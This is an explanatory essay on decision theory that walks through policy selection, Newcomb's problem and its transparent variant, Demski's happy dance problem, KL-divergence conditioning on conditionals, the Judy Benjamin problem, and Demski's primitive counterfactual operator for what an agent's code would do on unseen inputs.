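# How to represent what an agent's code would do on other inputs: counterfactual operators and logical statements about program outputs

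## What does an agent choose when it chooses a policy?

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose, given what it believes and wants. Most of the theory concerns single actions, such as carrying an umbrella today. One branch instead has the agent choose a policy, which is a rule that assigns an action to every observation the agent could make. To compare policies, the agent has to reason about what it would do on observations it never makes.

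In 2017 the researcher Abram Demski, crediting the idea to Scott Garrabrant, proposed a special operator for writing facts about what an agent would do on other inputs. For example, M□→H means that the agent would do a happy dance (H) if money appeared (M). Wei Dai, who had proposed an influential "updateless" decision theory in 2009, asked what advantage the operator had over a plain statement about the agent's program, S('M')='H', which means that program S outputs 'H' when given the input 'M'. Answering Dai requires some background on policies and why anyone would want to choose one.

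### Programs and policies

Treat the agent as a fixed computer program, S. It receives an input, which is a string of symbols describing what the agent observes, and it returns an output, which is a string naming an action. The same input always yields the same output. Suppose there are two possible inputs, 'M' (money appears) and 'N' (no money), and two possible outputs, 'H' (dance) and 'stay' (keep still). Then there are four ways to pair inputs with outputs:

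| Policy | Output on 'M' | Output on 'N' |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Always dance | 'H' | 'H' |
| Dance only on seeing money | 'H' | 'stay' |
| Dance only on seeing no money | 'stay' | 'H' |
| Never dance | 'stay' | 'stay' |

Each row is a policy. (In the happy dance problem, Demski's own example, the agent has a choice only when money appears, so only the middle column matters.) *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) defines a policy this way, as a map from observations to actions. For an agent that acts many times, *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* (Everitt, Leike and Hutter, 2015) extends the input to the whole history of actions and observations so far, and the policy returns the next action.

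A policy specifies an action for each input, although the agent will receive only one of them. If no money appears, an agent that dances only when it sees money will keep still, and so will an agent that never dances. An observer could not tell them apart, because their policies differ only on an input that neither received.

### Newcomb's problem

To rank its options an agent needs a utility for each outcome, meaning a number for how much it wants that outcome, and a probability for each outcome if it takes a given option. The expected utility of an option a is the average of the utilities, weighted by the probabilities:

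EU(a) = Σ P(outcome, if a) × U(outcome)

with the sum running over all possible outcomes. If a dollar counts as one unit of utility, a bet that pays $10 on heads and nothing on tails has an expected utility of 5. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, treat the main rival decision theories as agreeing on this formula and differing over how to read the "if".

Evidential decision theorists read it as conditional probability. The probability of B given A is P(B | A) = P(A and B) / P(A), the share of A's probability that falls on cases where B is also true. An evidential agent therefore asks how good the news would be if it learned that it had taken option a. Causal decision theorists think this wrongly counts outcomes that the action is evidence for but does not cause. Their agent holds fixed its probabilities for everything its action cannot affect, and asks what the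 action would cause.

In everyday cases, both methods usually lead to the same choice, but they lead to different choices in Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. Box A is transparent and holds $1,000. Box B is opaque and holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take only box B ("one-boxing") or both boxes ("two-boxing"). Before the agent chooses, a predictor who is right 99% of the time puts the $1,000,000 in box B if and only if she predicts that the agent will take only that box. She cannot change the contents afterward.

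An evidential agent calculates that one-boxing is worth 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000 and two-boxing is worth 0.01 × $1,000,000 + $1,000 = $11,000, so it takes one box. A causal agent reasons that the million is already in the box or not, so the probability q that the box is full doesn't depend on its choice. One-boxing is then worth q × $1,000,000, and two-boxing is worth exactly $1,000 more for every value of q, so it takes both boxes.

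Everitt and colleagues trace the whole disagreement to one term, which is the probability of a full box given its action for the evidential agent and the unconditional probability of a full box for the causal agent. They also point out that the predictor can be much less than 99% accurate. With these sums of money, the two calculations disagree once its accuracy is just above 50.05%. In a 2009 survey that Everitt and colleagues cite, 31.4% of philosophers favoured two boxes and 21.3% favoured one.

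Evidential reasoning does not always lead to better outcomes. Everitt and colleagues also describe a world in which a parasite makes its hosts fond of cats, and an agent has to decide whether to pet a kitten. The evidential agent refrains because petting is evidence of infection. But petting does not cause infection, so the agent gives up a pleasure without protecting itself.

### Choosing before looking

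In a variant that Yudkowsky and Soares credit to Gary Drescher, who described it in 2006, box B is also transparent, so the agent can see whether the million is there before it chooses. The predictor, often called Omega, filled box B if and only if she predicted that the agent would take only box B on seeing it full.

The words "on seeing it full" are essential, as Arbital's *Transparent Newcomb's Problem* explains, because they make the rule depend on a single entry in the agent's policy, the response to a full box. If the rule were instead to fill the box whenever the agent will end up one-boxing, Omega couldn't follow it with an agent that takes both boxes if B is full and only B if B is empty. If she filled the box, the agent would two-box, and if she left it empty, the agent would one-box. Arbital also keeps Omega slightly fallible, because otherwise an agent looking at a full box and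 thinking about taking both would be considering an action that its own evidence rules out.

Suppose the agent sees the million in box B. Evidential and causal reasoners then agree that it should take both boxes. The causal argument is unchanged, and the evidential agent no longer has a reason to leave the other box, since one-boxing gives it no evidence about contents it can already see. But Omega can predict this reasoning, so agents of both kinds nearly always find box B empty.

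The picture changes if the agent compares policies, using the probabilities it held before it looked. With Omega right 99% of the time about the response to a full box, the four policies have these expected values:

| If B is full | If B is empty | Expected value |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Take B only | Take B only | $990,000 |
| Take B only | Take both | $990,010 |
| Take both | Take B only | $10,010 |
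| Take both | Take both | $11,000 |

The best policy is to leave the $1,000 when the million is visible and take it when the million is missing. The extra $10 in that row comes from the 1% of cases in which Omega wrongly leaves the box empty. The empty-box case is easy to get wrong. In *Coherent Care*, Demski (2026) describes the problem with box B empty and has the policy-choosing agent leave the $1,000 even then. A reader replied that Omega asks only what the agent would do if the box were full, so an agent facing an empty one should take both boxes.

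Choosing in this way is *updateless*, meaning that the agent picks its policy using the probabilities it held before the observation, not those it would hold afterwards. *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory* (McAllister, 2011) describes a program that first computes the expected utility of every input-output mapping, without consulting its input, and keeps the best. It then looks up its actual input in that mapping and returns the corresponding action, so the observation affects the action only through this lookup. Soares and Fallenstein argue that an agent loses nothing by choosing this way, since any behaviour it could reach by updating first is already among the policies it compares.

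To argue that it is rational to leave behind $1,000 in plain sight, Yudkowsky and Soares appeal to precommitment. Causal and evidential agents warned of the transparent game in advance would both bind themselves to one-boxing, and it seems odd that they should need to bind themselves to do something they could simply do. Yudkowsky and Soares add that the game has the same structure as Derek Parfit's case in which a driver rescues a traveller from the desert only if she predicts that the traveller will pay her $1,000 once safely in town. Many people who would take both boxes think that the traveller should pay.

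Schwarz disagrees in *On Functional Decision Theory*, arguing that when the million is in sight, taking both boxes guarantees $1,000 more. For Schwarz, who does better depends on whom one compares. Two-boxers leave richer among people who see a full box, while one-boxers leave richer among everyone who enters the game.

As it stands, the precommitment argument also supports some bad choices. In *What decision theory provides the best procedure for identifying the best action*, Barnett gives the example of a gym membership that costs $600 and is worth $550 to the buyer, with a $100 discount for anyone who preregistered last year. The best plan was to preregister and then join. But a buyer who cannot remember preregistering, and thinks the probability of having done so is p, should expect to gain 100p − 50 dollars by joining, which is a loss whenever p is below one half. It is therefore foolish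 to act as if one had carried out the best plan when one may not have. Barnett still defends choosing by policy, provided the calculation includes the agent's uncertainty about its own past actions.

In a harder case for the updateless agent, a psychologist tosses a coin and asks for $5 if it lands tails. On heads he would have paid $1,000,000, but only to someone he predicted would pay the $5 on tails. Before the toss, a policy of paying has an expected value of $499,997.50, and a policy of refusing has an expected value of zero. After tails, paying just loses $5. Barnett would pay, but admits to having no compelling argument for it in this case. Demski, who is sympathetic to updateless choice, concedes that it has another drawback, which is that the agent needs prior probabilities to choose by and the decision problem doesn't supply them.

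Demski rejects the suggestion that the two camps are answering different questions, one about the best action now and the other about the best policy. For Demski, a decision problem is a setting in which we can place different decision procedures and see how well each does on average. By that test, one-boxing wins the transparent game outright. Someone who thinks of decision theory as advice to a person already standing in front of the boxes has little reason to accept the test, and I doubt the example alone could change their mind.

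### Two directions of "what if"

Comparing policies requires a kind of supposition that ordinary decision theory can mostly do without. The familiar question is what would follow if the agent acted otherwise, such as what I would have won if I had taken one box. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) calls this an action counterfactual, and uses "observation counterfactual" for imagining that different facts had come to light. For a policy, the part of an observation counterfactual that matters is the agent's response, or what I would do if I saw something else. M□→H is a claim of this sort, and it can be true or false even if M never happens. Demski remarked in 2017 that it runs in the opposite direction from the usual counterfactual, because it is about the actions the agent would take under outcomes it did not see rather than the consequences of actions it did not take.

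Demski and Garrabrant use a card game to show that such claims can matter even when nobody has made a prediction in advance. Alice draws a card that is equally likely to be high or low. She may show it to Bob, who then states his probability that it is high. Alice loses nothing if Bob is sure the card is low, 25 cents if he says one half, and a dollar if he is sure it is high. Suppose she draws a low card. Showing it would cost her nothing, but Bob understands how she thinks, so if she is someone who shows low cards, he will know that a hidden card is high. Showing low cards therefore costs her 50 cents on average over the two possible draws, while never showing a card costs 25 cents. Alice can see why she should hide the low card only if she considers what she would do with a high card, which she does not hold.

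### What varies when the program is fixed?

All of this treats the rows of a policy table as options, but S is a single program, and exactly one row describes it. To evaluate any other row, the agent has to suppose that S returns an output it does not return. Soares and Fallenstein raise the same difficulty for single actions. They note that a deterministic procedure in a deterministic world will select one action, so it is unclear what it means to ask about the others. Yudkowsky and Soares say that if a function returns a certain output on a certain input, there is no possible world in which it returns a different one, just as there is no world in which 6288 + 1048 is not 7336.

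Yudkowsky and Soares argue that the problem remains even if the agent imagines running a different program. Omega made her prediction by studying S. If the agent imagines that it runs a new program but that Omega's prediction stays the same, it removes the connection that made her reliable. If it imagines her prediction changing to match, it is again asking what would happen if S behaved differently from the way it does.

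Schwarz thinks the agent need not suppose anything impossible. It could suppose "I am the kind of agent who chooses A", which is true of some possible agents and false of others. Barnett's account is similar but ties the supposition to a physical object. The agent supposes a change in the earliest thing that embodies its decision procedure. For an artificial agent, this is its original source code, which is a cause of both the prediction and the action. The connection between them therefore depends on history. If two students independently write the same program, neither program is a cause of the other, and on Barnett's account an agent choosing its policy would not be choosing its twin's. Yudkowsky and Soares would have the two outputs vary together, because both machines compute the same function. When S moves from one row of the table to the next, is it supposing a different text for its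 program, or a different output from the same text?

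## Why can't the agent simply suppose "if I see money, I dance"?

The agent could try to avoid that choice by leaving its program out of the supposition, but this can lead it to the wrong action. "If I see money, I dance" seems to be a statement about ordinary events, such as money appearing and the agent dancing, and the agent already assigns probabilities to those. So it might condition on the statement and see how much it then expects to win. *The Happy Dance Problem* (Demski, 2017) gives a very small example in which an agent that does this chooses wrongly.

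### A dance that only costs money

There is some chance that the agent will receive a pile of money. If it does, it can do a happy dance or keep still, and it would rather keep still because dancing is embarrassing. With ¬ standing for "not", its utilities and prior probabilities are:

| World | Utility | Prior probability |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No money (¬M) | $0 | 0.5 |
| Money, no dance (M and ¬H) | $1,000 | 0.1 |
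| Money and a dance (M and H) | $900 | 0.4 |

The money appears half the time whatever the agent's policy, so dancing is worth 0.5 × $900 = $450 and keeping still is worth 0.5 × $1,000 = $500. The agent should therefore keep still. The only odd thing about the agent is that it expects to dance in four out of five of the cases where it gets the money.

Both figures rely on the chance of money staying at 0.5 under either policy, which isn't in the table. Similarly, the expected values for the transparent Newcomb's problem relied on the description of Omega, which gave the probability of a full box under each policy. One could always add a "policy" variable to the agent's beliefs and specify the probability of everything else given each policy. Demski calls this cheating, because filling in those probabilities requires already knowing how to condition on a policy. He suspects this trick kept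 him and his colleagues from noticing the difficulty.

Without that help, the agent needs to find an event among its three worlds that means "if M, then H". The standard choice in logic is the material conditional, M⊃H, which means "not M, or H". It is false only in the world where the money appears and the agent keeps still, so conditioning on it deletes that world and scales up the others until their probabilities add to 1. Conditioning on M⊃¬H, the policy of keeping still, deletes the world where the money appears and the agent dances.

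| World | Prior | Supposing M⊃H | Supposing M⊃¬H |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No money | 0.5 | 0.556 | 0.833 |
| Money, no dance | 0.1 | deleted | 0.167 |
| Money and a dance | 0.4 | 0.444 | deleted |
| Expected value | $460 | $400 | $166.66 |

So the agent dances. Both suppositions take probability only from worlds with money, so both make money less likely. Supposing that it keeps still lowers the chance of money far more, because the agent had assigned most of the probability of money to the world where it dances. It therefore dances to protect a chance of money that dancing doesn't affect. Something has gone wrong even before the agent compares the two suppositions. It expects $460 on average, and it must either dance or keep still when it sees money, yet each supposition makes it expect less than $460.

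This is not a close call that a slightly more embarrassing dance would tip the other way. With the same prior, the agent would go on dancing until the dance cost it $625 of the $1,000. What matters most is how strongly it expected to dance in the first place. If h is its probability of dancing given money, P(H | M), and money has an even chance, then the two suppositions are worth

supposing M⊃H: 900h / (1 + h)

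supposing M⊃¬H: 1000(1 − h) / (2 − h)

and these are equal when h is about 0.54. Above that the agent dances, and below it the agent keeps still.

### Should the agent have expected to dance?

A reader of the post objected to the prior, which gives dancing a probability of 0.4 even though an updateless agent will presumably never do the happy dance. The reader pointed out that Demski had made the same complaint about the smoking lesion problem in *Smoking Lesion Steelman*. The smoking lesion is a standard argument against evidential decision theory that works like the case of the parasite and the kitten, with a lesion in place of the parasite and smoking in place of petting. Demski called the problem ill-posed because it assumes that people with the lesion smoke more. If those people are evidential agents who refrain, they do not smoke more, and smoking is no longer evidence of the lesion.

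Demski accepted this as a serious issue and said he hadn't thought of it when writing. His first defence was that the smoking argument concerned agents that learn. A learning agent would notice how often it danced and correct its estimate, but an updateless agent keeps choosing by its original prior, so nothing forces that prior to be right. He did not find this defence very satisfying, since being badly wrong about oneself seems an especially damning failure.

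Suppose, then, that the agent must be right about itself. The objection still fails to rescue the material conditional, because an agent can be right about itself in two different ways. Keep the chance of money at 0.5 and move nearly all the rest to one response, leaving 0.001 for the other:

| Prior for a dance with money | Prior for money and no dance | Supposing M⊃H | Supposing M⊃¬H | Choice |
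| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.499 | 0.001 | $449.55 | $2.00 | Dance |
| 0.001 | 0.499 | $1.80 | $499.50 | Keep still |

The agent in the top row is nearly certain that it will dance, and it calculates that it should. To it, keeping still looks like a way of making sure that there is no money. Its expectations and its behaviour agree perfectly, and it is still giving up $100 for nothing whenever the money appears. Demski describes these as two *fixed points*, meaning beliefs about the agent that lead it to act in just the way they predict. (There is also an unstable one at the tipping point. An agent that dances 54% of the time, and expects to, is indifferent between the policies, but the smallest change in its expectations would push it to one side.)

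The agent or its designer could pick the better fixed point, which gives the right answer here. But whoever picks it has to compare $449.55 with $499.50, and those numbers come from two different priors. An agent with the top row's beliefs thinks keeping still is worth $2, and it cannot tell from its probabilities that keeping still would be worth $499.50 if it were a different sort of agent. Comparing the rows means asking what would happen under each policy, which was the original question. Demski takes this remedy as support for his conclusion because it brings in a counterfactual that the probability distribution does not contain.

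Demski also doubts that the remedy works in general. One way to build self-consistent priors is with a reflective oracle, a hypothetical device that answers questions about the outputs of programs that can consult the device. If a predictor also consults the oracle about the agent, picking a fixed point settles both the action and the prediction. But if the predictor recomputes the agent's behaviour in a slightly different way, the prediction may no longer be tied to the action, and the comparison may come out wrong. Demski allows that the more basic mistake may be giving an agent probabilities for its own actions at all, but he still sees the example as a warning about how not to define updateless choice.

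### Changing a conditional probability

Replacing the material conditional with another event over the same three worlds doesn't help. The agent thinks that if money appeared it would dance with probability 0.8, so the right event should have probability 0.8. But the worlds have probabilities 0.5, 0.1 and 0.4, so the only possible probabilities for an event are 0, 0.1, 0.4, 0.5, 0.6, 0.9 and 1. McNamara (2024), in *Learning 'If'*, gives a well-known example of the same obstacle, due to the philosopher Alan Hájek. "If I don't roll a 1 with this fair die, I'll roll a 2" seems like it should have probability 1/5, but every set of outcomes of one roll has a probability that is a multiple of 1/6.

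The agent can either describe its worlds more finely, so that there are more events to choose from, or stop looking for an event and revise its beliefs in some other way. *Conditioning on Conditionals* (Garrabrant 2017) took the second approach three months before Demski's post. The agent sets P(H | M) to 1 to suppose that it dances on seeing money, or to 0 to suppose that it keeps still. The rest of its beliefs should change as little as possible.

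"As little as possible" needs a measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another, and Garrabrant uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For probabilities P and Q over the same worlds it is

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(i) × log(P(i) / Q(i))

with the sum running over the worlds i. The divergence is zero if P and Q agree everywhere, and it is large if Q gives very little probability to worlds that P considers likely. It also depends on the order. Let P be a fair coin and Q a coin that lands heads three times in four. Then, with natural logarithms, D(P‖Q) is 0.144 and D(Q‖P) is 0.131, because in one case P does the weighting and in the other case Q does.

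Let P be the agent's old beliefs and Q its new ones. If Q gives no probability to a world that P considers possible, D(P‖Q) is infinite, so one cannot simply set the unwanted response to zero and look for the smallest divergence. One has to approach zero and see where the answer settles, and Garrabrant noticed that it matters how one approaches. He compared three procedures:

| Minimise | Requirement on the new beliefs | Effect on P(M) |
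| --- | --- | --- |
| D(Q‖P), weighted by the new beliefs | Q(H \| M) = 1 | Falls |
| D(P‖Q), weighted by the old beliefs | Q(H \| M) = x, with x approaching 1 | Unchanged |
| D(P‖Q), weighted by the old beliefs | Q(M and ¬H) = x, with x approaching 0 | Falls |

The *chain rule* for KL divergence explains the difference. It splits the total into a part due to the change in the chance of money and a part due to the change in the response to money. Write m and h for the old P(M) and P(H | M), write m′ and h′ for the new ones, and let d(a‖b) be the divergence between two coins whose chances of heads are a and b. Then

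D(P‖Q) = d(m‖m′) + m × d(h‖h′)

D(Q‖P) = d(m′‖m) + m′ × d(h′‖h)

The requirement on the policy fixes h′, so only m′ is left to choose. In the upper line, m′ appears only in d(m‖m′), which has its minimum of zero when m′ = m. This is true at every step as h′ approaches 1, so the chance of money stays at m.

In the lower line m′ also multiplies the cost of changing the response. The agent can make that cost smaller by lowering m′, since a change in how it responds to money counts for less if money is unlikely. For h′ = 1 the minimum comes at

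m′ / (1 − m′) = h × m / (1 − m)

so the odds of money fall by a factor of h. In the happy dance they go from 1:1 to 0.8:1, a probability of 0.444. Supposing that the agent keeps still multiplies them by 0.2 instead and gives 0.167. These are exactly the numbers that came from the material conditional.

If the requirement is to remove a world by shrinking Q(M and ¬H) toward zero, weighting by the old beliefs still lowers the probability of money. The smallest change keeps all the other worlds in their old proportions, so some of the lost probability goes to worlds without money. This is again conditioning on the material conditional. Garrabrant regards it as the right way to condition on an implication, and moving Q(H | M) to 1 under the old weights as the right way to condition on a conditional. He thinks minimising D(Q‖P) is the wrong direction.

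Garrabrant's example has two equally likely observations and two equally likely actions, all independent, so each of the four combinations has probability 1/4. Suppose the agent takes the first action if it makes the first observation. If the agent represents this by moving all the conditional probability given the first observation to the first action, that combination rises to 1/2, the two combinations with the other observation stay at 1/4, and the first observation keeps its probability of 1/2. If the agent instead removes the world with the first observation and the second action, the remaining three worlds get 1/3 each, so the probability of the first observation drops to 1/3. Garrabrant finds it most natural for a choice of action not to change the probability of the observation.

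This gives the right result in the happy dance. All the probability of money moves to the response the agent supposes, so dancing is worth $450 and keeping still is worth $500, however strongly the agent expected to dance. A reader got the same result from a causal model in which the money influences the agent and a policy replaces the rule by which the agent responds. Demski agreed that the two approaches coincide in this problem.

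### When the money depends on the policy

This supposition causes problems when the agent's policy should affect the probability of what it observes. For example, Omega may fill a transparent box depending on how it predicts the agent would respond to seeing it full. Suppose the agent thinks it is equally likely to one-box or two-box on seeing a full box, that it always takes both boxes on seeing an empty one, and that Omega is right 99% of the time. It then assigns probability 0.495 to a full box and one-boxing, 0.005 to a full box and two-boxing, and 0.5 to an empty box.

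Garrabrant's method keeps the chance of a full box at 0.5 under both suppositions. The agent therefore calculates $500,500 for one-boxing on a full box and $501,000 for two-boxing, so it two-boxes. The actual values are $990,010 for one-boxing and $11,000 for two-boxing. With the material conditional, the agent calculates about $498,000 for one-boxing and $10,900 for two-boxing, so it makes the better choice, but only because the material conditional again favours whatever the agent already expected to do in the world with the money.

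Demski thinks even a cleverer rule couldn't get both problems right from the probabilities, because they don't contain enough information. Giving the two problems the same numbers shows why. Suppose that in the happy dance problem the agent gets $1,001,000 if the money appears and it keeps still, $1,000,000 if the money appears and it dances, and $1,000 if the money does not appear, with prior probabilities of 0.005, 0.495 and 0.5 respectively. There is no predictor, and the agent just happens to expect to dance, so it should keep still. The game with Omega has the same utilities and probabilities, with "take one box" in place of "dance", but there the agent should take one box. Any rule that uses only the utilities and probabilities of the worlds must give the same answer in both problems, so it must be wrong in one of them.

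When Garrabrant proposed his method, he noticed the problem with Omega and suggested a repair. If Omega predicts by running a copy of the agent, the agent can include that copy in its model of the world and set both responses at once. When both one-box on seeing a full box, Omega fills the real box 99% of the time, and when both two-box she fills it 1% of the time, so each policy gets its correct value. Neither copy changes the probability of its own observation, but the copy Omega runs changes the probability of what the real agent sees.

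The agent has to know in advance where all its copies are, which Garrabrant found unsatisfying. Demski made a similar point to the reader with the causal model. He agreed that the approach can work if something first picks out the parts of the world that the agent controls, but he called that step magical. If the part inside Omega is left out, the agent will probably two-box even in the ordinary Newcomb's problem. And if Omega predicts by proving something about the agent's program rather than running it, it isn't clear that there is a copy to find.

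### Judy Benjamin

Philosophers had argued for decades about the same choice between divergences in a problem about learning. *A Problem for Relative Information Minimizers in Probability Kinematics* (Van Fraassen, 1981) introduced the problem, using the heroine of the film *Private Benjamin*. Judy is lost during war games. Her map is divided into a Red half and a Blue half, each with a Headquarters area and a Second Company area, and she thinks she is equally likely to be in any of the four areas. An officer tells her by radio that he doesn't know whether she is in the Red half, but that if she is, the probability is 3/4 that she is in its Headquarters area. What probability should she now assign to being in the Red half?

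Most people say it is still one half, because the officer has told her nothing about which territory she is in. Van Fraassen tested a principle that has her minimise the divergence weighted by her new beliefs. Judy's probability of being in friendly Blue territory then rises from 0.5 to 0.532, and van Fraassen joked that she seemed to be indulging in wishful thinking. As the officer's figure approaches 1, her probability of Blue rises toward 2/3. This leaves 1/3 for Red, the same drop from 1/2 to 1/3 as in Garrabrant's example.

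Grove and Halpern (2013), in *Probability Update*, add that Judy's probability of Blue goes up for every figure the officer could have given except one half. If she knew beforehand that such a message was coming, and that the figure would not be one half, should she become more confident of being in Blue territory before hearing it?

In *A new resolution of the Judy Benjamin problem* (2011), Douven and Romeijn defended the common answer, in which Judy changes her probabilities for the two Red areas as the officer described and leaves her probability of Red alone. This rule is called Adams conditioning, and they showed that it follows from minimising the inverse divergence. Papers on the subject write the old and new beliefs in different orders, so the way to identify a divergence is to check which beliefs do the weighting. *Learning From Conditionals* (Eva, Hartmann and Rafiee Rad, 2019)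 defines the inverse divergence as the one weighted by the old beliefs, confirms that minimising it is equivalent to Douven and Romeijn's rule, and proves that doing so leaves the probability of the "if" part unchanged. Garrabrant's method is the same as this one, because it also weights by the old beliefs.

They also agree when the conditional is certain. That case matters more here because a policy has no exceptions. Douven and Romeijn describe two sisters, Sarah and Marian, who plan to have evening drinks at a hotel. Marian learns that a wedding party will fill the indoor area if it rains, and tells Sarah that if it rains they can't have their drinks there. Sarah now rules out the possibility that it rains and they have drinks at the hotel. It would be strange for her also to think rain is less likely, as she would if she conditioned on the material conditional.

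Eva and colleagues disagree about this case. If Judy becomes certain that "if I am in Red territory, I am in the Headquarters area", she has learned exactly that she is not in the Red Second Company area. The standard rule for learning a fact is to condition on it, which lowers her probability of Red to 1/3. Van Fraassen had credited Peter Williams with this observation and thought it might justify the odd result. But it makes her probability of Red change abruptly. When the probability of Headquarters given Red is set to 0.999, the inverse divergence leaves Red at 1/2, and when it is set to exactly 1, Red falls to 1/3. Günther and Trpin (2022), in *Bayesians Still Don’t Learn from Conditionals*, see no reason why certainty should need a separate rule.

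To handle the drinks example, Eva and colleagues point out that Sarah learns more than the material conditional. She learns that if it rains, something will prevent drinks indoors. That fact is independent of the weather, so conditioning on it doesn't change the probability of rain. This seems right, but the original events, rain and drinks, are not enough to express what Sarah learns. Her beliefs must also include a statement about what would happen if it rained, which can be true on a dry day.

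Learning "if A, then C" should sometimes change the probability of A. Douven and Romeijn describe Kate, who hears from an inspector that if Henry robbed the jeweller, he also shot him. Kate doubts that Henry could shoot anyone, so she becomes more confident that he is not the robber. Eva and colleagues tried to cover such cases with an extra condition, under which learning "if A, then C" raises the probability of A when C was already likely and lowers it when C was unlikely. Günther and Trpin reply with a counterexample in which Laura often does a rain dance and her friend Bob expects her to do one. Bob then hears that if it is sunny tomorrow, Laura will do a rain dance. Under the extra condition, he should become more confident that it will be sunny.

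Grove and Halpern doubt that any mechanical rule will get all such cases right. They have Judy treat the message as a fact about what headquarters believes, and they give her probabilities for the different beliefs headquarters might hold. On their assumptions, ordinary conditioning leaves her probability at one half, whatever figure the officer gives. But they stress that the answer depends on details the story leaves out, such as what other messages headquarters could have sent. The updateless agent makes the supposition itself, so it has no sender to consider. It needs to know instead whether anything else in the world responds to its policy.

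McNamara also keeps ordinary conditioning, but gets the finer space by a recipe that needs no story about a sender. Each possibility is now an ordered list of worlds. The world at the head of the list is the actual one, and "if money, then dance" is true when the first world on the list that contains money is one where the agent dances. The probability of a list is that of drawing its worlds in that order, without putting any back. In the original happy dance problem, this divides the worlds without money in two:

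| Actual world | First world on the list with money | Probability |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No money | Dance | 0.4 |
| No money | No dance | 0.1 |
| Money | Dance | 0.4 |
| Money | No dance | 0.1 |

Now supposing that the agent dances removes probability 0.1 from the worlds with money and 0.1 from the worlds without it. Supposing that it keeps still removes 0.4 from each. The probability of money stays at 0.5 either way, and the policies are worth $450 and $500. McNamara proves that conditioning on lists always agrees with Adams conditioning, so this matches Garrabrant's result, but this time an event with probability 0.8 does exist.

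The lists fail against Omega for the same reason. The recipe fills in what the agent would do in worlds without money by copying what it does in worlds with money. In the transparent game, this makes an agent who faces an empty box 99% likely to be one who would have left the $1,000 behind if the box had been full, since such agents get 0.495 of the probability and two-boxers get 0.005. Those two figures should be swapped, because Omega leaves the box empty for two-boxers.

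## What does a primitive counterfactual operator add?

Demski's operator avoids this mistake because the agent no longer calculates its unseen responses from the ones it expects to see. In *The Happy Dance Problem*, he adds M□→H to the agent's beliefs as a *primitive*, a statement that is not built out of M and H and has its own probability.

M□→H stands for a fact about what the agent's code would do on a given input. It is like the fragility of a glass that nobody drops. If the agent's policy is to dance on seeing money, then M□→H is true even in a world where no money appears. Demski adds one rule of inference, by which H follows from M□→H and M.

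The material conditional M⊃H obeys the same rule, but M⊃H and M⊃¬H are both true in every world without money, so neither carries any information about the agent there, whereas M□→H is true in some of those worlds and false in others.

### Four worlds instead of three

The happy dance problem had a single world without money. The operator splits that world in two, according to what the agent would have done if the money had appeared. The worlds with money do not split, because the agent's action in them already shows how it responds to the money.

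McNamara's lists also produced four worlds, but their probabilities followed from the original three. The operator comes with no such recipe, so the agent's prior has to supply the probabilities, and it can do so in more than one way. Demski gave no figures for the four worlds. The two models below are an invented illustration, and both agree with his original probabilities of 0.4, 0.1 and 0.5:

| World | Utility | Unlinked model | Linked model |
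| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Money and a dance (M□→H) | $900 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Money, no dance (M□→¬H) | $1,000 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| No money, would have danced (M□→H) | $0 | 0.4 | 0.044 |
| No money, would have kept still (M□→¬H) | $0 | 0.1 | 0.456 |

In the unlinked model, the agent is disposed to dance with probability 0.8, and money appears with probability 0.5 whatever the agent's disposition. In the linked model, the agent is disposed to dance with probability 4/9, and money appears with probability 0.9 if the agent has that disposition and 0.18 if it does not. The worlds with money then have probabilities 4/9 × 0.9 = 0.4 and 5/9 × 0.18 = 0.1, as before.

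To evaluate dancing, the agent conditions on M□→H, which deletes the two rows where M□→H is false and scales up the others. To evaluate keeping still, it conditions on M□→¬H. The results are:

| Supposition | Unlinked model | Linked model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| M□→H | 0.5 × $900 = $450 | 0.9 × $900 = $810 |
| M□→¬H | 0.5 × $1,000 = $500 | 0.18 × $1,000 = $180 |

So the agent should keep still in the unlinked model and dance in the linked one. An agent that knows only the original three probabilities cannot tell which model it is in. This proves Demski's point that those probabilities contain too little information to determine what the agent should do.

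What they lack is a single number. Let q be the probability that no money appears and the agent would have danced. The original probabilities allow any q between 0 and 0.5, and the two policies are worth

dancing: 360 / (0.4 + q)

keeping still: 100 / (0.6 − q)

Dancing is better if q is below about 0.383, and keeping still is better if q is above that. Assuming independence gives q = 0.4, slightly above this threshold. If money had a 52% chance of appearing for an agent disposed to dance and a 43% chance for one disposed to keep still, that difference would be enough to make dancing worth the embarrassment.

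The formulas also show what went wrong with the material conditional. Under both suppositions, the agent kept the whole of the no-money world. When it supposed M⊃H, this was as if q were 0.5, and it got $400. When it supposed M⊃¬H, this was as if q were 0, and it got $166.66. These two values of q are incompatible, and each is the least favourable to the policy under consideration, so both policies looked worse than the $460 the agent expected on average. With any one value of q, the two policies average exactly $460 when weighted by the probability of each disposition. In the linked model, for instance, 4/9 × $810 + 5/9 × $180 = $460.

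The procedure used for the happy dance also works for the transparent Newcomb's problem, and only the agent's prior is different. If the prior divides the empty-box worlds correctly, with 0.005 for one-boxers and 0.495 for two-boxers, conditioning gives each policy its correct value.

### Lewis and Stalnaker

The symbol □→ comes from the philosopher David Lewis. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactuals* (2019) reads A□→C as "if A were the case, C would be the case". Lewis and Robert Stalnaker both explained such statements by comparing possible worlds. *From Causal Models To Counterfactual Structures* (Halpern, 2011) describes the idea this way: A□→C is true at a world if C is true at all the closest worlds where A is true. "Closest" means most similar.

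Demski's rule of inference is *modus ponens*. It holds on both accounts because no world is closer to the actual world than the actual world itself. If money does appear, the closest world with money is the actual one, so if M□→H is true, the agent dances.

Lewis and Stalnaker also accept the converse, that M and H together imply M□→H. Some philosophers find this odd. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Debates over Counterfactual Principles*, someone flipped a fair coin and it landed heads, yet it sounds wrong to conclude that if someone had flipped the coin, it would have landed heads. Demski does not state the converse, but it follows if one of M□→H and M□→¬H is always true. When the agent sees money and dances, M□→¬H must be false, since otherwise modus ponens would imply that the agent does not dance. So M□→H must be true.

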